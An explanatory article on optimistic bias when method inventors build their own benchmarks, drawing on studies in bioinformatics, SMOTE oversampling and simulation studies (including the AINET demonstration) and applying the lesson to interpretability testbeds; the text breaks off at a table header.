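# The self-assessment trap: when the authors of a method also build the benchmark that judges it

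## What the self-assessment trap is

Researchers are in the self-assessment trap when they must judge their own method against its rivals on a test they chose or built. The name comes from a computational biology paper, *The self‐assessment trap* (Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky, 2011), which describes how publishing rules push researchers into it. Referees and the editorial policies of journals such as *Bioinformatics* and *Nucleic Acids Research* require anyone who proposes a new algorithm to compare it with existing ones. The inventors end up as "judge, jury and executioner", and their algorithm comes out best in what Norel and colleagues call an unreasonable majority of cases. The situation is similar in interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, where groups often invent a method and also build the artificial model or dataset on which they show that it works.

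Norel and colleagues surveyed 57 papers in which authors had assessed their own methods, and looked at how many performance metrics each paper used. A metric is a score for ranking the competing methods. For example, a cautious program for finding mutations in tumor DNA will miss many real mutations but raise few false alarms, so its rank depends on whether the paper counts misses or false alarms. Most of the papers that reported the best performance for their own method used only one or two metrics. When a paper used more than two, the authors' method usually didn't come first on all of them. None of the 57 papers presented the authors' method as good but not the best.

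Norel and colleagues read this as a sign of selective reporting, in which authors show the niche where their method is superior. A simple calculation shows why the suspicion is reasonable. Suppose two methods are equally good, and chance alone decides which wins on each of five unrelated metrics. The new method wins on all five with probability (1/2)^5, about 3%, but it wins on at least one with probability 1 − (1/2)^5, about 97%, so an author who picks the metric after seeing the results can almost always report a win.

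But the same arithmetic weakens the inference from the survey. Winning on all three metrics is harder than winning on one, even for an author who chose the metrics in advance. The share of papers reporting wins on every metric would therefore fall somewhat as metrics were added, even in an honest literature. It is harder to explain why none of the 57 papers ranked its own method second. Part of the cause may be that researchers whose method came second never wrote it up, or that journals rejected the paper. This selection could happen without anyone adjusting a test, but a reader who takes the published wins at face value is misled either way.

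The Simply Statistics blog post *The self-assessment trap* (2011) recalls a Genome Informatics meeting where its author sat next to Ben Langmead, the developer of Bowtie. Bowtie is an aligner, a program that works out where short fragments of sequenced DNA belong in a genome. Speaker after speaker presented a new aligner, and every performance table had the speaker's own program first, Bowtie second, and many other methods below them. The post's author concluded that Bowtie was the best and that each speaker had tweaked the assessment.

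Bowtie's string of second places doesn't prove that it is the best aligner. Several others could all be better, and Bowtie would still come second in each speaker's table if the tables left out the other speakers' programs. But no speaker had any interest in flattering Bowtie, so its second places are better evidence than any of the first places. The general lesson is to look at how a method does in papers by people who did not invent it, and researchers have since measured how far those results differ from the inventors' own.

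### Methods, benchmarks and simulated data

In this literature, a method is a procedure for analyzing data, such as an aligner, a formula for estimating the effect of a drug, or a program that sorts cells into types. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* says that a new method is meant to bring the results of analyses closer to the truth. Oddly, the article notes, many researchers and most journal editors find studies that check whether methods do this less exciting than another new method. Clinical research works differently, since most published medical papers do not propose a new treatment. Where journals reward invention and not comparison, the inventor's own comparison may be the only one a reader can find. Eight years after the letter, Ellrott, Buchanan and colleagues (2019) still called self-reporting the predominant way of assessing algorithms in biomedicine,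 in *Reproducible biomedical benchmarking in the cloud*.

A benchmark is a test that compares competing methods on equal terms. According to Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, it needs at least a task, a metric and a way to authenticate the result. Authentication usually requires ground truth, the correct answer against which to score each method. Sometimes a laboratory can supply it. For example, biologists can measure a protein's three-dimensional shape, slowly and at some expense, and then see which program predicted it. In other cases nobody has the answer. A tumor contains several populations of cells that descend from one another, but nobody has a record of their family tree. Ellrott and colleagues describe a contest to reconstruct such trees, for which the organizers simulated tumors with known histories.

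Simulated data have a known ground truth because the researcher chooses the truth first and generates the data from it. Suppose two methods estimate how strongly the dose of a drug affects blood pressure. The researcher decides that each extra milligram lowers the pressure by exactly 2 units and has a computer generate 100 imaginary patients by that rule, plus random noise. The researcher then runs both methods on the patients' data, without giving them the rule, and records how far each estimate is from 2. Repeating this a thousand times and averaging the results reduces the effect of chance. A comparison of methods on artificial data with a known ground truth is called a simulation study. The rule and its settings (the 2, the 100, and the amount and shape of the noise) make up the data-generating mechanism.

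The researcher chooses every one of those settings. Five settings with four possible values each give 4^5 = 1,024 scenarios, and a paper has room for perhaps a dozen. Trying another scenario often takes minutes, and nobody outside the project sees the ones the researcher dropped. Some scenarios will suit the new method better than others. It may do well with few patients but lose to other methods with many, or it may handle only one shape of noise well. Simply Statistics called the habit pervasive in statistics because the simulations that statisticians commonly use to assess performance are easy to tweak.

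A fixed real dataset takes away most of these choices, because its size and noise are already set. If other groups have published scores on it, a reader can also check whether a rival method scored worse in the new paper than in its own. The author still chooses which dataset to show, how to clean it and what to score. Simulation has the large advantage that the correct answer is known exactly, at least for the artificial data. But Ellrott and colleagues concede that simulated datasets may not fully capture the underlying biology. A score from a simulation also always depends on the simulator, and the organizers of the tumor contest were able to rescore the methods as they improved theirs.

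### Why interpretability builds its own tests

Interpretability researchers are in much the same position as the people reconstructing tumors. A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is a neural network that computes with billions of stored numbers. For each piece of text, it computes a long series of intermediate numbers, its internal activity, before it produces an output. Anyone who has the model can read all of these intermediate numbers, but nobody can tell what they mean just by reading them. An interpretability method is supposed to identify which concepts the activity represents, or which parts of the network perform a given task.

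One popular tool for finding concepts is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of a few learned directions. Write the activity at one point in the model as a list of numbers x. The SAE approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where b is a constant, each d is a direction that the SAE has learned, and each f gives the strength of that direction in the text at hand. There are usually many more directions than there are numbers in x, but for any one text nearly all the strengths are zero. In the classic version, training minimizes the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the total of the strengths, and the penalty is what keeps the sum short. The hope is that each learned direction matches a feature, a direction in the model's activity that stands for one concept, such as French text or a medical diagnosis.

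Other methods look for circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts and connections that carry out a given task, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "the keys on the table". Researchers typically disable parts of the network, or replace their activity with activity recorded on a different sentence, and check whether the model still gets the task right. The parts the model needs for the task make up the circuit.

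The answer is hard to check because nobody has a list of a real language model's true features or a diagram of its true circuits, and no laboratory can measure them as it can measure a protein. A small approximation error shows that an SAE's sum closely reproduces the model's activity, but very different sets of directions might do so about equally well. Experiments on the model help, since a researcher can strengthen a direction and see whether the output changes as expected, but a part can affect the output without being what the researcher says it is.

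So researchers build testbeds, which are artificial models or datasets with known ground truth. They can plant features in synthetic activity and see whether an SAE recovers them, or construct a small network that runs a known algorithm and test whether a circuit-finding method identifies the parts that implement it. As in a simulation study, the builder decides how many features there are, how often each one occurs, whether they tend to occur together and how much noise obscures them, and very often the builder also has a method to promote.

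### Three meanings of "bias"

Optimistic bias is the amount by which a method looks better in its authors' evaluation than in evaluations by others. The term does not specify the cause, and people who complain of bias can have quite different causes in mind.

Deliberate cheating is the most obvious form of the problem, though it is hard to prove from outside. Norel and colleagues mention authors who hide information or quietly cut corners, and note earlier complaints of the same kind about supercomputer testing. In *Toward better benchmarking*, Boutros, Margolin and colleagues (2014) recall a pair of 2006 papers from Duke University that claimed to predict the prognosis of lung cancer patients and the response of several cancers to chemotherapy. Most of the results failed to replicate, which Boutros and colleagues attribute to programming errors, data-entry errors and "possible fraud".

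Unconscious choices probably account for far more. Stolovitzky and colleagues stress that self-evaluation gives a biased result even when nobody intends it. Developers know their own method well and run its rivals on default settings. They look for bugs when their method does badly on a dataset, but not when it does well. Knowing the answers in advance makes this worse. Boutros and colleagues write that in the early 1980s, developers of programs for predicting protein structure tested them on unblinded data, and the field came to believe it had essentially solved the problem. The first blinded test, in 1994, showed that it had not.

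The remaining source of bias is a test that rests on the same assumption as the method. An SAE assumes that a model's activity is a sum of a few directions from a large stock. If its inventors build a testbed by adding up directions in the same way, the SAE should do well, and a rival that looks for, say, concepts arranged around a circle may do badly. The result will favor the SAE even if the inventors fix every setting in advance, tune the rival with care and report every metric. The test is still worth running, because a method that fails when its own assumption holds is useless. But it is a mistake to read the win as evidence about real language models, where the assumption may not hold.

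These problems need different remedies. Publishing the code and every result would expose a good deal of cheating, and hiding the answers from the developers guards against many unconscious choices. Neither addresses an assumption shared by the method and the benchmark, so somebody with different beliefs about how networks work has to build the test.

### The question for interpretability

Errors of this sort can spread widely before anyone notices. Boutros and colleagues cite a design error in an early version of GCRMA, a program for processing measurements of gene activity, which may have put incorrect values into thousands of papers before systematic benchmarking revealed it. More recently, Andreoletti, Mangul and colleagues, introducing a workshop on benchmarks in computational biology, warned that untrustworthy evaluations can lead entire research programs to pursue false leads. Computational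 biologists have had a name for the problem since 2011. Some of them run open contests, such as the DREAM challenges, in which the organizers set the test and developers submit their methods.

Interpretability researchers build their own testbeds, but this doesn't prove that the field repeats the pattern, because a method can win on its authors' testbed by being good. To find out, we need to measure the own-testbed advantage, which is how much better methods score on their authors' testbeds than on other groups', after allowing for method quality and testbed difficulty. In the simplest model, a method's score on a testbed is the sum of the method's quality, the testbed's easiness, and a bonus *a* if the same group made both.

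For example, group A's method might score 90 on A's own testbed and 70 on group B's, while B's method scores 80 on B's testbed and 75 on A's. Subtracting the two away scores from the two home scores and halving the result cancels out quality and easiness, which leaves the bonus, a = (90 + 80 − 70 − 75)/2 = 12.5 points. This calculation needs all four scores. A paper in which group A compares both methods on its own testbed contains only two of them, 90 and 75. The 15-point gap between them mixes the difference in quality with the bonus, and no amount of care within that one paper could separate the two. In this example, the bonus accounts for 12.5 of the 15 points, and A's method is better by only 2.5.

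## How often new methods win in their authors' papers and in other people's

Counting wins is a cruder measure than the own-testbed advantage because it ignores the size of each win. But it requires only published papers, so researchers have been able to do it for whole fields. In all of these counts, a new method hardly ever loses in the paper that introduces it. The counts differ in how well they can separate biased testing from the simpler explanation that new methods really are better.

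### Forty-three new methods and no failures

Over more than ten years, hundreds of papers had each claimed that a new way of classifying patients by their gene activity beat the existing ones. This made Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster suspicious. Their paper *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2013) surveyed articles published from 2010 to 2012 in seven journals in bioinformatics, computational statistics and machine learning. It focused on supervised classification, in which a program learns from labeled examples to sort new cases into categories. Of about 5,100 articles, 55 were on this topic and compared at least two methods on real data. Forty-three of them introduced a new method, and the other 12 only compared existing ones.

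None of the 43 papers reported that the new method did worse than its rivals. Of the 12 pure comparisons, 5 named no clear winner. The two kinds of paper used similar numbers of datasets, methods and metrics, so the scale of the testing doesn't explain the difference.

But "never worse" is a weaker result than "always best". Boulesteix and colleagues sorted the 43 papers into three groups of roughly equal size. Slightly more than a third claimed that the new method was generally more accurate. Others claimed similar accuracy plus some other advantage, such as speed, or better accuracy in special cases. The rest claimed only that the new method was about as good as the competition, which is more modest than anything Norel and colleagues found in their 57 papers. Boulesteix and colleagues admit that their sorting, which they based on each paper's conclusions and not its figures, was highly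 subjective.

The survey can't show how much of this is bias. The 43 papers and the 12 papers tested different methods on different data, and a pure comparison has no new method that could win or lose. Methods that fail also tend to go unpublished. Boulesteix and colleagues imagine ten teams with the same promising idea, which doesn't work. Eight teams get disappointing results and publish nothing. The ninth sees a significant improvement by chance, and the tenth adjusts the method until it wins on the datasets at hand. Readers then find two papers in favor of the idea and none against it, although nine of the ten teams did nothing wrong.

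There is also the innocent explanation that people invent methods to improve on the old ones and usually succeed, in which case new methods should usually win. Testing this requires a comparison of the same two methods by someone with no stake in either.

### The same pairs of methods, judged by others

In *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) compared how often new methods for preparing DNA methylation data win in the papers that introduce them and in other people's papers. Cells attach small chemical tags called methyl groups to their DNA, and a chip known as the 450K measures these tags at about 450,000 places in the genome. The raw readings need cleaning before anyone can compare patients. Part of that cleaning is normalization, which tries to remove differences that come from the measurement and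 not from the patients. Researchers had proposed dozens of methods for preparing the data and had tested them against each other many times, so there were many comparisons to count.

The design relies on later papers that introduce neither of the two methods being compared. Suppose the inventors of method B publish a paper in which B beats an existing method, A. Another group then invents method C and compares it with both. They want C to win, but they have no reason to care whether A or B comes second, so their paper is a neutral source on how A compares with B, even though it is biased about C. Bowtie's many second places were informative for the same reason. A benchmark that introduces no method is also neutral about A and B.

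Buchka and colleagues identified 27 relevant studies. They then looked for every pair of methods that had been compared both in the paper introducing the newer method and in at least one later paper by people who had developed neither. For each comparison they recorded whether the newer method did better, counting a tie as half a win.

| What counts as one comparison | Newer method wins in its authors' papers | Newer method wins in neutral papers | Gap |
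|---|---|---|---|
| A whole paper (19 pairs) | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) | 30.4 points |
| A substudy (28 pairs) | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) | 22.0 points |

If the inventors had won at the neutral rate, they would have won about 12 of the 19 comparisons instead of 18.

A substudy is one of several separate tests within a paper, each typically covering a different aspect of performance. The count by substudies has more pairs because it includes every substudy, while the count by whole papers leaves out those that covered only some of the paper's methods. The neutral rate is nearly the same in both counts. The inventors' rate is more than 11 points lower in the count by substudies, because inventors do report individual tests that their method loses. Their method loses about one in six substudies, but in almost every paper they still conclude that it is better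 overall.

### Do new methods win because science progresses?

B may well be better than A, since its inventors have usually studied A and its weaknesses. But then B should also beat A when somebody else runs the test. Buchka and colleagues point out that each pair of methods acts as its own control, because B is newer than A by the same number of years in every paper that compares them. If progress were the only cause, B would win about as often in neutral papers as in its inventors' papers. Progress could explain why newer methods win 64% of neutral comparisons, but not why the same methods win 95% of the time in the papers that introduce them.

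The control isn't quite perfect, because Buchka and colleagues pooled the 77 neutral comparisons, so a pair of methods tested in ten later papers counts ten times as much as a pair tested in one. If the newer method was weak in the pairs tested most often, the pooled neutral rate would be too low. Anyone could fix this by averaging within each pair first, since the data are public.

Careless testing is a more serious alternative. Boulesteix and colleagues had warned in 2013 that researchers who introduce a method C may give A and B too little attention. Random mistakes pull a win rate toward 50%, so they could open a gap even if no inventor was biased. We can work out how many mistakes this would take. Suppose that the newer method really is better in 94.7% of pairs, and that neutral papers get the order wrong with probability e. Their win rate would then be

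0.947 × (1 − e) + 0.053 × e = 0.643

which gives e ≈ 0.34. Neutral papers would have to get the order wrong about a third of the time, while the inventors' papers made practically no mistakes. So many errors are only likely if most of the methods are almost equally good. In that case, the inventors should have lost far more often than once in 19 comparisons.

So most of the gap is probably optimistic bias, but that doesn't mean the inventors did anything improper. The ninth of the imaginary ten teams would produce the same pattern, because its method wins in its own paper by luck and then wins only about half of the later comparisons. The pairing removes the effect of progress, but it doesn't separate the effect of tweaking from that of publication bias.

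Two equally good methods would each win half of their comparisons, so Buchka and colleagues take the neutral rate of 64% as a sign that newer methods are better on average. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for bias. A pair was counted only if somebody later tested both methods again. This left out methods that nobody took up, which were probably the worse ones, so 64% is likely too high for new methods in general.

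Gardner, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained software development, not number of citations or journal choice*, covered a much wider range of software. They collected 68 neutral benchmarks, which together ranked 498 bioinformatics programs. A program's age did not predict its accuracy. Continued work on the program did, but only weakly, with correlations of 0.15 to 0.23 between accuracy and measures such as the version number, the number of code changes and the number of contributors. This doesn't contradict the methylation result, because a program from 2008 may have had a decade of improvements since then, but it gives less reason to expect a method to win simply because it is new.

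### How far to trust the methylation numbers

Buchka and colleagues present their study as an illustration and list its weaknesses. They did not search the literature systematically or judge the quality of the papers. The person who extracted the results knew which papers introduced a method and expected those papers to favor it. This person had to judge some blurred or ambiguous graphs by eye, so the expectation could have widened the gap. Boulesteix is an author of both the 2013 plea and the methylation study, so this study, too, was done by people who already had a view about the result.

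Other errors could have narrowed the gap. Nobody could verify that the neutral authors were really neutral. If some were friends or former colleagues of B's inventors, the neutral rate is too high and the true gap is wider than 30 points.

The methylation study also has no valid confidence intervals, because its comparisons depend on one another. A paper that ranks five methods supplies up to ten pairs, and if its dataset suits one method, the four pairs that include that method all shift in its favor. Treating all 77 neutral comparisons as independent would give a 95% interval of roughly 54% to 75% for the neutral rate. A valid interval would probably be wider and may well include 50%, the rate expected if newer methods were no better than older ones.

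The study's most important limit is that it counts only which method won, not by how much. When methods are close, a small bias in the inventors' favor can turn many narrow losses into narrow wins. A 30-point gap in the win rate is therefore compatible with authors who overstate their methods' accuracy by very little.

### SMOTE and its 68 winners

The literature on SMOTE gives a better idea of the sizes involved. SMOTE is a technique from 2002 for data in which one class is rare. For example, a bank might have records of 10,000 honest payments and 50 frauds. A program that calls every payment honest is right 99.5% of the time and useless. SMOTE creates additional artificial frauds for the program to learn from. It picks a real fraud x and one of the frauds most similar to it, y, and places a new example at a random point on the line between them:

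new example = x + λ(y − x), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1

Many researchers have since published variants that pick x and y differently, place the new point elsewhere, or delete some examples afterwards. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed 76 papers from this literature, including 69 that proposed a method for rare classes and tested it. In 68 of the 69, the authors' own method came out best overall. Of these 68 papers, 27 reported no exceptions and 41 reported at least one.

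These 68 wins can't be combined into a ranking. Whenever a later study included a former winner, that study's own method beat it. Steady progress would produce the same record, but after more than twenty years of small improvements, the best variants should also be far ahead of plain SMOTE in anyone's tests.

Intharah and colleagues describe the largest independent test of SMOTE variants, in which Kovács ran 85 of them on 104 datasets in 2019. One of the four scores was the AUC, the probability that a program rates a randomly chosen rare case above a randomly chosen common one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With each of the four learning programs Kovács used, the best variant beat plain SMOTE's average AUC by only 0.003 to 0.009. Even that probably overstates the improvement, because the best of 85 similar techniques owes part of its lead to luck. Plain SMOTE did help in this test.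 With one of the programs, for example, it raised the average AUC from 0.857 to 0.900.

Kovács did not include the strongest modern learning programs. Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022) included them in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?* and found that balancing the classes helps weak programs but doesn't improve the predictions of strong ones. They also observed that earlier studies had demonstrated the benefit by focusing on the settings where it exists. In *Tabular Imbalanced Learning*, Liu and Luo (2026) compared more than 40 methods for rare classes, including SMOTE-type techniques, on 57 datasets and found that none was consistently the best, which is hard to reconcile with 68 overall winners.

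Intharah and colleagues also ran their own test, which comes close to the paired design. They compared nine simple variants with plain SMOTE on 42 tasks, using two strong learning programs. No variant's median difference from SMOTE was larger than 0.002, either in AUC or in a related score that puts more weight on finding the rare cases, and none of the 36 differences was statistically significant. Some of the same variants had looked clearly better in their inventors' papers, where RSMOTE had a median gain of 0.021 and beat SMOTE on 21 of 27 datasets, and FW-SMOTE had a median gain of 0.018 and beat it on 30 of 42.

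Five of the nine variants had no usable public code, so AI agents rebuilt them from the published descriptions. The rebuilt RSMOTE did not reproduce its paper's results. A rebuilding error could explain this, although the same setup reproduced the paper's numbers for plain SMOTE. FW-SMOTE came close to its published numbers, but its advantage over SMOTE appeared only when its settings were chosen on the test data.

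This test also covered only simple variants that keep all the original data, and it left out the six methods with the largest published gains. The inventors had often used other scores, which depend on where a program draws the line between "rare" and "common". A variant can improve such a score by moving the line, without getting better at telling the classes apart. Some of the published gains may therefore be real but achievable with much less work, by moving the line directly.

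Even so, most of the published gains were small. Of the 23 papers that reported a comparable difference from SMOTE, 17 had a median within 0.03 of zero in either direction. On the score that Intharah and colleagues selected by a fixed rule, AB-SMOTE beat SMOTE on only two of eight datasets, but its authors were still among the 68 who ranked their own method first. As in the methylation study, some authors published results that went against their own method. In the 29 papers with usable dataset-by-dataset scores, the new method won 79% of the comparisons that weren't ties, close to the 83% for methylation substudies.

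Intharah and colleagues also found that new methods did not win more often on datasets that their authors had altered or generated. The new methods won 75% of the decided comparisons on such data and 80% on original data. This exploratory result is evidence against the simplest suspicion, that authors routinely doctor their data to produce wins. A more common weakness was choosing settings by looking at results on the test data, which authors did in about half of the 71 studies whose evaluations Intharah and colleagues examined.

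The figure of 68 of 69 describes prominent papers, not the whole literature. Intharah and colleagues picked the papers by hand, favoring highly cited ones, while a systematic search found 3,097 records that met their criteria for proposing a method. AI agents did most of the coding, with blind second passes and author checks on samples. Publication bias probably also raised the count.

### The one exception

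Of the 69 papers, only *Certified Interpolation Oversampling* (Yadav and Vijay, 2025) reports no advantage over simple alternatives. It is also the only one with a preregistered test, meaning that Yadav and Vijay fixed the datasets, rival methods, scores and rule for success before they saw any results. To succeed, their method, CISO, had to rank above every other SMOTE-type method with at least three of four learning programs and beat plain SMOTE by a statistically significant margin.

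Across 37 datasets, CISO's average score was within 0.01 of SMOTE's with each of the four learning programs. With each program, either leaving the data alone or duplicating rare cases at random had the best average rank. Yadav and Vijay state that CISO missed the criterion and that no sophisticated method in the comparison consistently beat the simple ones.

Preregistration still left them free to choose what to emphasize. In the abstract, they don't mention the missed criterion. They describe CISO as "statistically equivalent to SMOTE" and point out that it came second of eleven with one of the four programs. A test that fails to find a difference does not establish equivalence, although the small differences in score suggest that the two methods are close. They also stress another goal, a guarantee that many of the artificial examples keep a minimum distance from the common class, which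 CISO can meet without predicting any better. The 2013 survey would have counted this as similar accuracy with another advantage.

A single paper can't show that preregistration led Yadav and Vijay to report that CISO failed their test. Researchers who preregister may also be more willing to report a disappointing result, and this paper appeared as a preprint, so it didn't need a journal's approval. But because Yadav and Vijay had fixed the test in advance, they could not switch to a more favorable one without readers noticing.

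## A made-up regression method that simulations could be arranged to favor

Papers rarely include the tests that authors ran and dropped, so counts of published wins can't show how authors obtained those wins. In *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) reported such tests for a statistical method they invented. They expected the method to be no better than an existing one, and their preregistered simulation study confirmed this. They then changed the study step by step until the method looked like an improvement.

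### How AINET works

The method predicts whether something will happen to a patient, such as a complication after surgery. The standard tool for this is logistic regression, which multiplies each of the patient's measurements by a coefficient, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ

probability = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

With few patients and many measurements, logistic regression tends to fit coincidences in the data. The elastic net, a well-known refinement, counteracts this with a penalty on large coefficients:

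penalty = λ × [α(|β₁| + … + |βₚ|) + ½(1 − α)(β₁² + … + βₚ²)]

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty and α sets the mix of its two parts.

AINET, short for adaptive importance elastic net, gives each coefficient its own weight in this penalty. It runs a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, to rate the importance of each measurement. Each coefficient's weight is 1 minus its measurement's share of the total importance, so more important measurements get a lighter penalty.

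AINET's weights hardly differ from one another. With 50 measurements they average 0.98, and even a measurement with a tenth of the total importance has a weight of 0.90. AINET is therefore nearly the same as the elastic net, and Pawel and colleagues expected it to perform no better on the data they planned to simulate.

### The preregistered study found no advantage

The main criterion was the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome:

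Brier score = average of (outcome − forecast)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% adds 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe. When events are rare, even a large improvement lowers the score only slightly, because uninformative forecasts already score low. If 5% of patients have a complication, for example, a forecast of 5% for everyone scores 0.0475 without distinguishing between patients.

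The protocol compared AINET with logistic regression, the elastic net, a random forest and the adaptive elastic net, which sets its penalty weights by a different rule. Pawel and colleagues varied the number of patients, the baseline frequency of the event, the correlation between measurements and the number of events per variable, which indicates how much information there is for each coefficient. If 50 of 1,000 patients have the event, there are ten events per variable with 5 measurements but only half an event per variable with 100. They dropped combinations with fewer than 2 or more than 100 measurements, which left 128 scenarios, and planned 2,000 repetitions of each.

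AINET and the elastic net performed almost identically in all the simulated scenarios. Logistic regression beat AINET in most of them, as expected, because the data were simulated from a logistic regression model. AINET did better than logistic regression with 100 patients, at most one event per variable and an event that wasn't too rare, but the elastic net also improved on logistic regression in such small samples. The adaptive elastic net was the only competing method that AINET beat in almost every scenario.

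### Three changes that made AINET look better

Pawel and colleagues first changed the data-generating mechanism. In the protocol, every measurement had a linear effect on the outcome. In the new version, only a few measurements affected the outcome (sparsity), and there was a non-linear effect. With these changes, AINET beat logistic regression when there were few events per variable.

The elastic net still did about as well as AINET, so they removed it from the comparison. They noted that an author might excuse this by saying that the remaining methods include one that is less flexible (logistic regression), one that is more flexible (the random forest) and one of similar flexibility (the adaptive elastic net). This sounds fair only to a reader who doesn't know that AINET had already beaten the adaptive elastic net in nearly every preregistered scenario.

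AINET still wasn't ahead in some conditions, so the last change was to show only conditions with few events per variable. An author could defend this by pointing out that journals want short papers, or by presenting AINET as designed for data with many measurements and few patients.

| Study design | AINET against the elastic net | AINET against the other rivals |
|---|---|---|
| As preregistered | Virtually no difference | Mostly behind logistic regression, almost always ahead of the adaptive elastic net |
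| New data-generating mechanism | Slightly better at most | Ahead in some conditions, not behind in the others |
| Elastic net removed | Not shown | Same scores as before |
| Only few events per variable | Not shown | Same scores, with the less favorable conditions left out |

The differences were small at every step. Pawel and colleagues plot them for a selection of conditions with highly correlated measurements, on an axis that runs from −0.03, in AINET's favor, to 0.01. AINET's largest lead in the plot is therefore no more than about 0.03, even after all three changes. Removing the elastic net and the less favorable conditions hid some scores from the reader without changing any of them.

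The final claim might be true as worded, since AINET does beat logistic regression when there are few events per variable. But nearly all of the improvement comes from the ordinary elastic net penalty, and the random forest weights, the only new part of AINET, add almost nothing. A reader could discover this only from a comparison with ordinary elastic net, which is missing.

One deliberately arranged example shows that simulations can be made to favor a method, but not how often this happens. Pawel and colleagues think that hardly anyone does it on purpose. The statistician Bradley Efron warned in 2001 that it is "easy to inadvertently cheat by choosing favorable examples", a remark quoted in *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research* (Pawel and Siepe, 2025).

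### Eighteen questionable practices

The three changes come from a longer list of questionable practices, which Pawel and colleagues sort by the stage of the study.

| Stage | Questionable practices |
|---|---|
| Design | Leaving open the goals, the data-generating mechanism, the competing methods and their settings, the scoring criteria, or the treatment of failed runs; not working out how many repetitions the study needs |
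| Execution | Changing the data-generating mechanism, the rivals, the scoring criteria, the number of repetitions or the random seed to get a desired result; tuning only some of the methods; including or excluding runs for the same purpose |
| Reporting | Showing only the conditions with the desired result; presenting an after-the-fact finding as a prediction; leaving out the simulation's margin of error; not sharing code; describing the study too vaguely for others to repeat it |

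The random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. A new seed produces new artificial data from the same mechanism, so an author can try several seeds and keep the one that gives the new method its best results.

Researchers have to decide how to treat failed runs, since a method sometimes produces no answer, or one that a criterion can't score. In the AINET study, for example, the random forest often gave probabilities of exactly zero or one, and one of the secondary criteria doesn't work with such forecasts. Dropping these runs may limit the comparison to the easier datasets, while giving them the worst possible score greatly favors a method that rarely fails. Either rule can be reasonable, so it is tempting to choose between them after seeing the results.

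Readers usually can't tell which rule the authors used. Pawel and Siepe report a review of 482 simulation studies in four journals that publish statistical and psychological methods. Only 23% of the studies mentioned failed runs or missing results, 14% explained how the authors handled them, and 47% shared their code. Some of the studies that didn't mention failures may have had none, but readers can't tell which.

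### Selecting on noise and selecting on conditions

An author who reports only the most favorable scenario can mislead readers in two ways, and the remedies differ. For any scenario,

measured advantage = true advantage + chance error

so the scenario with the largest measured advantage may owe it to luck, to a real advantage in that scenario, or to both.

Suppose the new method has no true advantage anywhere, so that the author selects purely on noise. If the author tries K independent scenarios with normally distributed errors of the same size, the best one will look better than it is by about 1.54 standard errors on average for K = 10, and by about 1.87 for K = 20. A significance test doesn't solve the problem. A one-sided test at the 2.5% level produces a false win 2.5% of the time in a scenario fixed beforehand, but the chance of at least one false win in K scenarios is

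1 − 0.975^K

which is about 22% for K = 10 and 40% for K = 20.

More repetitions make such a false win smaller, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of repetitions. With 100 times as many, the lead in the best of 20 scenarios is exaggerated by only a tenth as much. False wins remain just as common, though, because the lead needed for significance shrinks at the same rate. To make them rarer, the author needs a stricter threshold. Dividing 2.5% by 20 brings the chance of at least one false win in 20 scenarios back to about 2.5%.

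Boulesteix and Strobl (2009) studied this kind of selection in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, using 124 variants of programs that classify patients by their gene activity. They made some of their datasets by randomly shuffling real data. If shuffling breaks the link between genes and diagnosis, no variant can predict anything, and the one that scores best is only lucky. The best of 124 independent variants would look about 2.6 standard errors better than it really is. Variants tested on the same patients tend to make similar mistakes, so the actual exaggeration should be smaller.

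Suppose instead that the method's true advantages in five scenarios are +3, +1, 0, −1 and −3 points. On average it is no better than its rival. An author who selects on conditions reports only the first scenario, where the method leads by 3 points. That lead is real and will still appear with a million more repetitions or with new seeds, but it doesn't show that the method is better in general.

AINET's lead over logistic regression was mostly of this second kind. Pawel and colleagues chose 2,000 repetitions to bring the standard error of a Brier score down to 0.0001. If the differences between methods were about that precise, picking whichever of 20 scenarios favored AINET most by chance would add only about 0.0002 to its lead, on a plot whose axis extends to 0.03. An interpretability group that builds its testbed around its own method's assumptions has the same problem, no matter how many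 networks it trains.

| Remedy | Against selecting on noise | Against selecting on conditions |
|---|---|---|
| More repetitions | Shrinks the false lead | No effect |
| Stricter significance threshold | Makes false wins rarer | No effect on a real lead |
| New random seeds for the chosen scenario | Exposes the false lead | No effect |
| Reporting every scenario tried | Lets readers allow for luck | Shows where the method loses |
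| Fixing scenarios and rivals in advance | Prevents picking after the fact | Helps only if the author doesn't already know which scenarios are favorable |
| Scenarios chosen by others | Works if they report all the results | Takes the choice away from the author |

Fixing the design in advance also depends on honesty because, as Pawel and colleagues concede, an author can run the simulations first and register the protocol afterwards.

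### Earlier demonstrations with classifiers and clustering

The AINET experiment drew on an older one with real data. In *Over-optimism in bioinformatics*, Jelizarow, Guillemot and colleagues (2010) tested what they call a promising idea for classifying patients by gene activity. Their classifier used a public database of gene groups, on the theory that the activity of genes in the same group rises and falls together. It didn't improve predictions, but the researchers had thought of ten variants along the way that differed, for example, in how they treated genes belonging to several groups. The researchers could also select genes by three procedures and keep 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 of them, which made 12 settings.

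For each of four datasets, Jelizarow and colleagues picked the setting in which the original version made the fewest errors, and then the best of the 11 versions in that setting. They then tried each chosen combination of setting and version on the other three datasets. For each dataset, the table compares the result of the combination chosen on it with the average result of the three combinations chosen on the other datasets.

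| Dataset | Patients | Error rate of the combination chosen here | Average error rate of those chosen elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
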